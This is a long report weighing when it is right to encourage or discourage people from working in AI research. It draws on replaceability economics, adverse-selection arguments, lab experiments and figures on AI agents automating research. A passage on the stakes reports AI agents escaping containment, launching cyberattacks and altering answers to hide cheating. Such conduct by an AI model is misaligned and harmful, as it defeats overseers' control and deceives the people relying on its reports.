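# The ethics of encouraging or discouraging people from working in AI research

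## What is being asked, and how the dispute arose

The ethical question is when it is right to urge a talented person to enter AI research, stay out of it, or resign from it. Most people who argue about this think that AI could do severe harm, and they face a dilemma that would arise with any technology someone fears. They can urge talented people to avoid the field, hoping that AI will develop more slowly, or urge them to join it and make AI safer. Either approach may backfire, because discouraging people may deprive the field of those who would have been careful, while encouraging them may bring in able researchers who end up making AI more powerful sooner.

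Published advice mostly addresses people deciding whether to take an AI job themselves. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated", because the answer varies with the role, the company and the person. This report is about whether to urge others to take such jobs or to refuse them. People deciding for themselves know their own skills, motives and other offers, but someone trying to persuade an audience knows little about most of its members and cannot choose who will listen.

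So the answers can differ. Suppose a researcher has an offer from a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and would do the work better than the next candidate. Accepting may well be right, but it doesn't follow that the researcher should tell a lecture hall of students to apply to the company. 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of roles at such companies speed up progress towards AI that would transform society, and most of the students who were hired would presumably take one of those roles.

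A persuader may do any of four things, and an argument for one need not support the others. The first is to encourage people to enter the field. Zershaaneh Qureshi does this by passing on a playbook for moving into work on AI risk within months and assuring people that they need not be technical to help. The second is to discourage people from joining. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on an online forum, reproduces a complaint to the staff of 80,000 Hours that their job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants of risky past behaviour. The third is to urge people already inside to leave, as Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, did in an open letter headed "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". The fourth is to help those who want to leave. On the page *What should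 you do next?*, 80,000 Hours advises people at these companies and names some who went elsewhere, such as Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI and now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. The same page lists OpenAI employees who stayed, raised concerns and obtained commitments, so offering help does not presuppose that a person ought to leave.

These acts affect people in different positions. A student who stays out of the field gives up a possible career but has no influence yet to lose. An experienced employee who leaves takes knowledge with them and may give up a say in decisions, but may also attract attention that a student never could. Objections to persuasion apply least to helping someone who has already decided to leave, though making departure easier may persuade a few people who were undecided.

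A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that trains the most capable AI models. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. An engineer who finds ways to train a larger model on more data has a capabilities job, of the kind that 80,000 Hours thinks contributes most to speeding up AI development. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to reduce the harm they could do. A researcher who tries to work out what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer has a safety job. Many jobs are neither, such as marketing the products, which involves no research but helps bring in the money that pays for the next model.

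The first kind of research is defined by its effect and the second by its intention, so a single piece of work can be both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It has helped developers control their models, and most people in the field count it as a safety technique, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has arguably also sped up the whole field. Someone doing capabilities research may still be a safety-minded researcher, meaning one who takes severe harm from AI seriously and would give up speed, money or status to reduce it.

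The stakes depend on how dangerous AI is. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves, that AI agents smarter than any person may exist within a couple of years, that their aims may differ from those of their overseers, and that competition leads every company to spend too little on safety. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), pointed to agents that had already escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Such incidents show that AI systems sometimes act against instructions, but not that one could kill everybody. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to that outcome for at least three years, and thinks companies can reduce the risk through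 costly monitoring and delay. (Mechanize, a company that was hiring engineers, sponsored the post; Decker says his views are independent of it.) *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026), from the AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project, raises a more radical doubt. It treats "general intelligence", the single capacity that IQ tests purport to measure, as a fiction, and questions predictions that machines will acquire more and more of it. This objection seems to bear less on Benton's version of the fear, which requires only that machines surpass people at enough particular things. The main reason for keeping people out of the field rests on fears like Benton's, and even someone who shares them still has to ask whether keeping people out would help.

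### The split of 2022 and 2023

The dispute began among people who shared a fear of advanced AI. Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) compared their situation to one in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to the same community and went to the same parties. People with this fear had helped found the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and safety researchers from OpenAI had started Anthropic. Readers kept asking Alexander why the AI safety movement was not more hostile to these companies, or why its members did not at least show some disapproval when a friend went into capabilities research.

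He answered that a campaign of shaming would mostly hurt "the companies most capable of feeling shame" and hand the lead to others who cared less. He added that the companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. He also said that safety research needed to recruit AI researchers, who generally like AI research and might come to see the movement as an enemy.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thought the movement had dismissed slowing AI down too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who expected AI might kill everyone had spent years on how to build safe AI and very little time on how to avoid building dangerous AI. She used "slowing down" to cover less progress overall, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, or a halt to certain kinds of work until people had strong grounds to think them safe.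 Her list of ways to do it includes convincing researchers to stop pushing AI forward, and helping those who think their own work might kill everyone to refuse it together. It also includes stronger measures for people who remain unpersuaded, namely negotiation, payment or public reproof.

Grace answered people who thought technology unstoppable by listing valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution or ethics. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Early researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own experiments. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, and countries reached that position without an explicit agreement. Grace argued that people often coordinate without a treaty because they share a strong sense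 that something is "not done", which is also why they don't wear Victorian dress in the street.

The cases are fair evidence that restraint is possible. They are weaker evidence that persuading individuals one at a time would work, because in most of them a regulator or a whole profession imposed the restraint, so a scientist who held back had less reason to fear that a less scrupulous colleague would take over. The recombinant DNA moratorium comes closest to what someone trying to persuade AI researchers would want, and in that case the scientists stopped together. Grace claimed no strong view on whether to attempt any of this. She thought the first guess should be "probably", and that people should think for a good while before ruling it out.

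Opinion was just as divided on the worker's question. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought best informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take a role that advances capabilities, and eleven answered. One wrote that capabilities work hastens "the destruction of everything", and that this effect far outweighs any good influence on colleagues. Another replied that commercial incentives already far exceeded anything 80,000 Hours' readers could add, and wanted people who understood the risk throughout the companies. A third expected the skills junior staff gained to outweigh the harm they did. A fourth found the considerations roughly balanced but worried that recruits would make friends among AI researchers and come to think the danger overblown without ever meeting a good argument for that view. 80,000 Hours had picked people with a range of opinions,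 so the answers show which positions people held but not how common each was.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the danger from advanced AI, held one of the firmest positions. Rob Bensinger wrote up Soares's views in late 2022 as *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*. Soares argued that researchers should pause capabilities work, and that those unwilling to pause should at least stop publishing it. Unpublished results still leak, he reasoned, but they probably shorten the time left before AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities) by much less than published ones.

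In 2023 Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked everyone who did it "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. Soares thought it imperative to build AGI eventually, but expected it to kill everyone if it arrived before its builders understood what they were doing. He suggested that they instead study why modern AI works as well as it does, alongside others committed to not using the findings to push the frontier in the meantime.

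In the comments, Soares narrowed the appeal to exclude safety researchers whose work sometimes advanced capabilities as a regrettable side effect, although he expected some people to pass off capabilities research as safety research. One reader asked what the point was, since anyone likely to come across the post would claim the exemption. Another agreed that the exemption offered a convenient rationalisation but thought the post would still have a substantial effect. Soares defended the appeal by saying that many people advance capabilities openly and on purpose, and that it is worth asking them to stop. That is true, but the post gives those people little reason to agree, because it reports his expectation of disaster without arguing for it. The readers most willing to comply would have been those who already shared that expectation.

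In the same comments, one reader who had looked for a safety job and could not find one asked whether the request also ruled out front-end programming at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a company some way behind the leaders, or a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI. The reader was advised to build applications of existing AI and to avoid even front-end and infrastructure work for a company that advances the frontier. Someone else proposed that safety organisations hire such people in large numbers to keep them out of capabilities research. Another comment objected that this would give others a reason to go into capabilities research.

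80,000 Hours took a middle position in its June 2023 review, revised in 2024. It thinks a reasonable rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly accelerates progress towards transformative AI, but it allows exceptions for roles that reduce risk more than they add to it.

### The return of the question in 2026

The question came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff still at the company endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Bengio's letter followed in October. Alexander then published "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) disagreed. Alexander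 replied to Buterin, and on 3 December *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) discussed that reply.

In 2023, Soares asked for less capabilities research, and a researcher could have met that request by quietly changing jobs. SURA, as Buterin describes it, addresses employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world. It asks them to stop work at once and then explain the danger to the media and governments, so leaving quietly would meet only half the request. The case for the newer appeal therefore depends partly on what other people do after hearing the warning, and a persuader could defend it even if the company filled the vacancy the next day.

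An objection from the earlier round applies to both appeals. The people who heed a warning about AI will tend to be those who care most about safety, so if they stay out or leave, they leave the work to people who care less. Alexander had raised this objection about companies, and a commenter on a 2022 proposal for *a strategy like "get existing top AGI researchers to stop"* raised it about individual researchers.

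## Whether one person's absence makes a difference

That objection assumes that when a careful person stays away, someone else does the work. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. If nobody replaced the person, the field would have one fewer researcher and AI would develop slightly more slowly, which is what most people who discourage recruits hope for. If an equally able person always stepped in, discouragement would only change who works in the field, without slowing it.

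A person's impact in a job depends on how replaceable they are. It is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what happens if they turn it down and it goes to whoever would otherwise have had it. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, applied this counterfactual test to career choice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in the developing world. Such jobs are competitive, so if Sophie declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie's impact is therefore one life a week.

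MacAskill did the same subtraction for work that causes harm. If Sophie refuses an engineering job at a petrochemical company, another engineer takes it, and the company emits as much carbon dioxide as before. It may even emit a little more, because Sophie would have cared about the emissions and a typical engineer would not. This forecast seems right, provided that the company finds another engineer who is about as good. Whether it excuses Sophie for taking the job is a separate question.

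MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than this. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had already pointed out, as one complication, that the replacement usually leaves another job, which a third person then takes, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Iteration Effect and argued that one has to consider every step in the chain. Suppose a safety researcher turns down a frontier AI company, the company hires someone from a university instead, and the university appoints someone who has just finished a doctorate. The company loses only the difference between its first and second choices, but the university also loses something, and its loss may well be larger.

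80,000 Hours came to regret how it had used replaceability in its early advice. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Todd admitted that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The argument shows only that people's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If it is half as large, someone in a very harmful job could still do a lot of harm. Todd also worried that the idea had put some people off jobs where they would have done good, because they assumed that the next applicant would do just as well, and he apologised for this. He advised anyone who wanted a better estimate to ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

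Someone weighing a job offer can sometimes follow that advice, but someone trying to persuade a lecture hall has to rely on what usually happens when people withdraw from a field. The usual result depends on whether employers have a fixed number of posts or adjust the number to how many people are available.

### Fixed posts and markets

Suppose a safety team has money to hire ten people and will fill every place. If one of its ten best candidates doesn't apply, the eleventh gets in, and the team loses only the difference between the two candidates. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives barrister training places in Britain as a real example. The number of places is more or less fixed, so an extra applicant doesn't produce an extra barrister.

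Candidates can differ in both skill and values. When hundreds of good people apply for a job, the tenth and eleventh best may be almost equally skilled but have different values, because an employer ranks applicants mainly by skill and may never learn what they would give up to reduce the risk. For example, two people might be equally good at testing a model for dangerous abilities, but after a bad result one would insist on delaying the release and the other would look for a reason to discount the result. If the first person stays away and the second takes the job, the company works just as fast but its tests are less useful.

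Over a longer period, companies don't have a fixed number of posts. They hire more people when good ones are plentiful and cheap, and fewer when they are scarce. The standard way to estimate the effect of one person's withdrawal then uses two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers cut their hiring when pay rises by 1 per cent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows. When someone withdraws, pay creeps up until the posts that employers give up, together with the newcomers whom the higher pay attracts, account for the missing person. Only the posts given up are a loss of labour to the field, so:

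share lost = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

If the elasticity of demand for researchers is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 1, the field shrinks by one third (0.5 ÷ 1.5) of the number who leave. In a field of 1,000 researchers, if 30 heed a warning and leave, pay rises by 2 per cent. Employers respond by cutting 10 posts (1 per cent), and the higher pay draws in 20 more people (2 per cent). The field ends up with 990 researchers, including 20 newcomers whom the warning did not put off.

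These numbers are illustrative. As 80,000 Hours points out, economists have estimated elasticities for very few occupations, and the estimates can differ widely. For the supply of nurses to a single hospital, one study estimated an elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one estimated 0.1. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the share lost would be about 12 per cent with a supply elasticity of 3.8 and 83 per cent with one of 0.1. Todd, in a comment on a blog post, guessed that the share is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 in ordinary job markets. The calculation therefore gives a persuader good reason to doubt that the share is zero or one, but little help in choosing a number in between.

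The share is an average, so it can apply to one person even though no company changes its salaries because one applicant withdrew. Most withdrawals change nothing, but occasionally one makes a company give up on a post. If a thousand withdrawals would remove 333 posts, each removes about a third of a post in expectation. This reasoning fits a persuader better than a lone applicant, since a persuader who succeeds at all persuades several people.

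Some employers don't seem to behave like this. The blogger Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* described firms that hire everyone who clears a certain standard and expand as fast as they find such people. If a qualified person stays away from a firm like that, the firm has one worker fewer, and all of that person's labour is lost. A commenter on the post replied that firms lower the standard when people leave the sector and raise it when the sector gets crowded, so over time the result comes closer to the ordinary calculation. That seems right over a decade but is much less clear over the couple of years in which Benton expects AI agents smarter than any person. A company can lower its standard in a week, but people who are not yet researchers need years to become good ones, so over a short period the supply of experienced researchers hardly responds and more of the labour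 is lost.

### How scarce the best researchers are

The calculation also treats workers as roughly interchangeable, but AI companies have behaved as though some of theirs are hard to replace. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years, and that Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, was joining for $200 million over several years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described offers above $100 million for the first year and reported that rivals were raising pay to keep their staff. Meta disputed the reports. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a spokesman said people had "misrepresented" the packages "all over the place", and the company's chief technology officer told employees that only a small number of leadership roles came with premium pay.

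Even on Meta's account, a few people were worth an extraordinary amount to it, so it must have thought the next candidates much worse. If such a person gave up AI research, their employer would probably lose a lot even if it filled the post the same day. But high pay doesn't show that the post would stay empty. It suggests that supply is inelastic, since no salary can produce another researcher with Pang's experience within the year, and this raises the share lost. It also suggests that demand is inelastic, since a company that will pay $200 million rather than go without is unlikely to drop the post, and this lowers the share lost. If both elasticities were 0.1, the share would be one half.

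In the pay war, Meta hired people who already worked for its competitors, and each move left a vacancy. When a researcher leaves the field altogether, a rich company can likewise fill the post by hiring from an employer that pays less, which then has a vacancy of its own. The last employer in this chain may be a start-up or a university group that can't pay enough to replace the person it lost. So a warning that persuades a senior person to quit may end up harming a frontier AI company less than it harms a smaller employer, which may have been doing safety research.

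Few people in a persuader's audience are worth $200 million to an employer. At entry level, where people's skills transfer to other industries, 80,000 Hours expects supply to be more elastic than demand, so that when one person stays out, the field loses less than half of that person's labor. A talented student who stays out of AI research is therefore probably easier to replace than a leading researcher who quits, though a few students will become leading researchers, and nobody can reliably predict which.

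### Do refusals slow anyone down?

In November 2026 this old argument came up again over jobs in alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some people think that work on aligning today's models, which they call prosaic alignment, does more harm than good. They think its methods will probably fail on AI far beyond human ability. Meanwhile, they argue, the work helps companies release products sooner and makes a frightening failure that might lead humanity to pause AI development less likely. Others reply that researchers are learning things that may carry over to more advanced AI, and that the methods should at least make it safe to use AI a generation or two beyond today's, which could then help with the research.

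In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) considered this a good debate for independent researchers but a "completely misguided" reason to turn down or resign from an alignment post at a frontier AI company. Halberstadt argued that plenty of excellent engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if one refuses, an equally good engineer who doesn't care whether AI could destroy humanity will accept, and the refusal would not slow OpenAI "one jot". Halberstadt added that employees have more influence than outsiders, and advised anyone who joins to announce beforehand what would make them leave, so that friends can hold them to it.

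A commenter, RationalElf, argued that if someone equally good will do the job equally well, a person who refuses it loses nothing and can do something useful elsewhere. But RationalElf disputed that premise, saying that alignment posts at the top companies sometimes stay empty for lack of strong candidates, or go to people noticeably worse than others who might have taken them. RationalElf based this on personal acquaintance with alignment staff, many of whom seemed unreliable or went through periods of getting very little done. The commenter also thought that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the advocacy group Encode probably reduce the risk more per employee than most companies' alignment teams do. Both are short of people, and only someone who cares about the danger is likely to fill their posts.

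Halberstadt answered that a shortage of good candidates matters only to someone who would be significantly better than the alternative, which is unlikely because the companies' pay and prestige attract strong applicants. The post was for people whose other option is outside AI safety, such as Halberstadt's own job in ordinary software engineering. Anyone with a more useful safety job, Halberstadt said, should keep it. An equally talented replacement would also work on different things, concentrating on methods that help release the current model, even if they could never work on a more advanced one.

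That last reply strengthens the argument by basing it on the gap in values rather than on replaceability alone. But the argument now requires alignment staff to have some choice over what they work on, because a company that assigns the tasks would get much the same research from either person. Both sides have only impressions of how skilled the replacement would be. If RationalElf's impressions are accurate, refusals do sometimes leave a team weaker, and someone who thinks prosaic alignment speeds up releases could count that as a success.

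Halberstadt also noticed that the same reasoning seems to recommend capabilities jobs, since someone equally good would take those as well. In a footnote, Halberstadt concedes that there is no clear-cut answer, but suggests that frontier research is "obviously bad" while prosaic alignment is borderline enough for the other considerations to decide it. That distinction is a judgement about the work and doesn't follow from replaceability. If a replacement really is just as good, taking the job doesn't change the pace of research, whichever kind of work it involves.

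The post is also hard to apply to persuasion because its claim concerns one applicant, and a boycott involves many. The first person to refuse may be replaced by someone equally good, but if fifty refuse, the company has to go fifty places down its list, and at some point the candidates get worse. A persuader can therefore expect Halberstadt to be roughly right about speed if their audience is small, but not if it is very large.

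### When AI systems do more of the research

All these arguments assume that the replacement is a person. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported figures that OpenAI published in November. Without human intervention, AI agents at the company completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

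OpenAI also asked 101 people how they valued agents against colleagues. The median respondent said they would trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, but a team that would make this trade could presumably also manage if a few members resigned, as long as it kept its agents.

Other companies are moving the same way. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate,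 and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check that judgement.

Automation makes the elasticity calculation misleading. If AI agents can do a researcher's work at a similar cost, employers will not pay much more to replace a person who leaves. Demand for human researchers then becomes very elastic, and the share lost approaches one because no other person takes the post. By the formula, the person was nearly irreplaceable, even though agents continue the research. The calculation measures the change in the number of researchers, but people worried about AI care about how much research is done and how carefully.

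But agents don't take over every part of the job at once. A researcher might spend four days a week writing code and running experiments, and one day deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents take over the coding and experiments, the researcher can direct up to five projects. If that person then leaves, five projects lose their director instead of one. How much this matters depends on who else could direct them. A company with more researchers than it needs for coding can promote many of them to direct projects, so researchers with ordinary judgement become easier to replace, while the few with exceptional judgement become harder to replace.

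OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published earlier, in September, supports part of this picture. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once. The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November figures still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas that they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop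 progress from accelerating further, according to the summary of its report in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Human judgement may be a scarce resource in AI research for only a few more years.

People will probably keep another kind of judgement for longer, because it comes with authority. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, the company restricted where the model could run. Over the following week, the computing power used for research on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Few refusals by individual researchers could have had such an effect. But about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. If a group of employees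 refused to work on one project, the company would presumably give that project's machines, and the agents running on them, to another.

For someone deciding whom to persuade, this means the student's choice matters less than it did in 2022, at least in terms of labour. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before a student who started a doctorate in the autumn of 2026 would normally finish it. If the company comes anywhere near that date, urging such a student into or out of capabilities research will do little to change the pace of AI progress. That pace increasingly depends on the people who decide what the agents work on and when to stop them.

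## The argument that discouragement leaves the field to less careful people

Even when a warning hardly slows AI research, it can change who does the research. Adverse selection here means a process in which the people who leave or stay out are those whose presence was most valuable. The argument that warnings about AI cause it runs as follows:

1. Warnings about AI persuade mainly safety-minded people.
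2. The people they persuade leave AI research or never enter it.
3. The research goes on without them.
4. The people who remain, and those who fill the vacancies, care less about safety.
5. The values of the staff affect how safely a company builds AI.
6. Therefore, the warning makes AI less safe.

*Devil's Advocate*, a reply to Soares's request that people stop advancing AI capabilities, makes an early version of this argument. It grants that a field may be dangerous, then considers what happens if someone urges all the thoughtful people to avoid it. Progress slows if few people have the right background, and may stop if the field lacks a "critical mass" of contributors. But if the field already has enough contributors, the appeal mostly removes the conscientious ones. The essay places AI in this last category, so it encourages thoughtful people to join the strongest teams and be a voice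 of reason there.

These outcomes can occur together, though. A field with plenty of people may still slow down a little when some of them leave, and slower research by slightly less careful people could be safer on balance. So someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if the loss of care outweighs the slowdown plus any good the warning does by alarming the public or governments.

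### A worked example

Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers, 300 of them safety-minded, and a published appeal persuades 20 per cent of the safety-minded researchers and 2 per cent of the others to quit. Then 60 safety-minded researchers and 14 others leave, and the safety-minded share falls from 30 to 26 per cent (240 of 926). If employers fill the 74 vacancies from an applicant pool that is 15 per cent safety-minded, they hire about 11 safety-minded people, and the share falls to 25 per cent (251 of 1,000). To get back to 300, employers would have to hire 60 safety-minded people for the 74 posts.

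Now suppose that the appeal leads 10 per cent of safety-minded people and 10 per cent of the others to leave. More people leave, but 270 of the remaining 900 are safety-minded, which is still 30 per cent. That share falls when safety-minded people leave at a higher rate than others, however many people leave in total.

| | Researchers | Safety-minded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any appeal | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
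| Appeal moves mainly the safety-minded; posts stay empty | 926 | 240 | 26% |
| The same appeal; employers refill every post | 1,000 | 251 | 25% |
| Appeal moves 10% of everyone; posts stay empty | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| The same appeal; employers refill every post | 1,000 | 285 | 28.5% |

In the last row, the appeal persuades careful and less careful people at the same rate, but the share of careful people still falls if the replacements come from a less careful pool.

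In an ordinary job market, employers would refill some of the posts and give up the others. If they gave up one third, as in the earlier example of elasticities, the uneven appeal would leave about 975 researchers. If progress depended only on the number of researchers, work that would have taken 40 months would take about 41. The persuader would have delayed progress by about a month, but the safety-minded share would have fallen from 30 to 25 per cent. The delay would probably be even shorter now that AI agents do so much of the work.

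All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how different groups of AI researchers respond to an appeal. They do show that an appeal could have a modest effect on any one company's mix of staff even if it is ten times as persuasive to careful people as to everyone else. But if it persuaded 80 per cent of the safety-minded and 8 per cent of the others, and employers refilled every post from the same pool, the safety-minded share of staff would drop to about 10 per cent.

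### Who heeds a warning

Public departures fit the premise that safety-minded people are the ones who respond to discouragement. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers and executives who gave public warnings as they left AI companies. One was the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who warned that "the world is in peril".

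These stories are weaker evidence than they look. Journalists write about people who leave with a warning, not engineers who quietly join a start-up. The people in the stories had also seen their companies from the inside, and may have left without anyone urging them to.

Still, the premise is plausible for an appeal that works by argument, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to give up a good job over it. Appeals can also work through shame. If AI companies became as disreputable as tobacco companies, people who never think about AI risk might turn them down to avoid awkward conversations with their families. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, note that two large tobacco companies disclosed recruiting difficulties to regulators and shareholders. Recruiters also reported that Facebook struggled to attract staff after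 the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. Disrepute probably affects a wider range of people than argument, but it may still put off scrupulous people most.

The 2023 essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* objects to what it calls individual withdrawal, mainly because of who it affects. In individual withdrawal, people concerned about AI risk stay out of the field, or keep their research to themselves, for fear of speeding AI up. The essay contrasts this with two other ways to slow AI down. A government limit binds everyone in its territory, whether or not they care about the danger, while an agreement among leading companies to pause capabilities research affects only those worried enough to agree. The essay doesn't oppose every slowdown, and someone who finds it convincing could consistently campaign for a law while advising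 students not to boycott the field.

A law resembles the appeal in the worked example that moves 10 per cent of everyone. A pledge to quit together doesn't, even though it sounds like coordination. If only safety-minded researchers sign, they leave the field to the same people as if they had resigned one by one. Leaving together may give them bargaining power or publicity, but those benefits are different from the benefits of a slowdown that affects everyone.

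### Where the persuaded go

The example also treats everyone who leaves as lost to the field, though many only change employers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, criticising it for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and moved to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted other top engineers too. When a safety-minded researcher makes such a move, the share of safety-minded researchers falls at OpenAI and rises at Anthropic, but stays the same across the field.

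Other people leave the companies to work on AI policy or to join organisations that test AI models. One commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* objected that people who refuse capabilities research are often bright and go on to do other valuable work, and that such work loses each one who takes a capabilities job instead. If 20 of the 60 safety-minded people in the example joined an understaffed evaluation group, they might do more for safety there than all 60 did before.

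The essay's argument is strongest for people who have no such alternative. It describes young people who are good at science and worried about AI but decide against a doctorate in the field because they'd have to publish a paper. A student who chooses an unrelated subject instead contributes nothing to safety, and the slowdown from one unwritten paper is presumably tiny. Discouraging people from AI research is therefore less risky when they are also told where else to go.

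### Who takes the vacancies

The premise that less careful people fill the vacancies has some experimental support from other kinds of work. Schneider, Brun and Weber created small labour markets in a laboratory in Zurich. First, 240 participants played a game in which they could earn more money by lying about the roll of a die, but the lie could take money from another player and cost a UNICEF fund the price of treating one child for malaria. Sixty-six lied for gain, and nearly all the others told the truth.

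The participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for paid work as advisers. In some markets, the adviser had to recommend an option that was good for both the client and UNICEF. In others, the adviser had to recommend the one option out of ten that paid the client nothing and took away a malaria treatment, and had to assure the client that this option would save the most children.

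In the markets for harmful advice, the liars asked for work in 90.6 per cent of rounds and the other participants in 61.6 per cent. The liars were also 27 percentage points more likely to get work. In the markets for honest advice the two groups behaved alike, so some other difference between them, such as a greater need for money, is unlikely to explain the gap. Harmful advice paid roughly 1.5 to 3 Swiss francs more per round because so many people avoided it.

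Refusing did some good in that experiment, since an employer who couldn't hire an adviser gave no bad advice. Schneider and colleagues ran another, with 354 participants, in which refusing did no good because a computer took any of the four jobs in each market that participants turned down. In the harmful version, the worker chose a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read, and moved donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun control. Workers could pay 0.2 francs to move less money. The computer never paid, so a participant who cared only about the result had a reason to take the job.

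Participants who had been honest in the die game nevertheless asked for this work less often than the liars, in 79.4 per cent of rounds compared with 96.8 per cent. The liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to get it. One person left the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not affect the donations.

This is close to what the argument about AI predicts. Scrupulous people avoided work they thought wrong, even though this let someone less scrupulous do it. But the experiment also gives an idea of how much difference that made. Honest workers paid to limit the harm, or to increase the benefit in a matching set of beneficial jobs, in 40 per cent of cases, and workers who had lied did so in 16 per cent. A harmful job shifted the balance between the two organisations by 1.2 francs, or by 0.8 if the worker paid to limit it. At those rates, the average shift would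 be about 1.04 francs with an honest worker and 1.14 with a liar, so replacing an honest worker with a liar would increase the harm by about 9 per cent. The rest of the harm came with the job, because workers could prevent at most a third of it.

Schneider and colleagues also found that people in harmful jobs paid for the better outcome 17 percentage points more often than people in beneficial ones. They had expected the opposite, since the liars tended to take the harmful jobs. People in harmful jobs may have been able to afford it because those jobs paid more, or they may have wanted to make up for having taken them. After the researchers adjusted for pay, the gap shrank to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant. Either way, people who accept disreputable work don't always do it as badly as their earlier behaviour would suggest.

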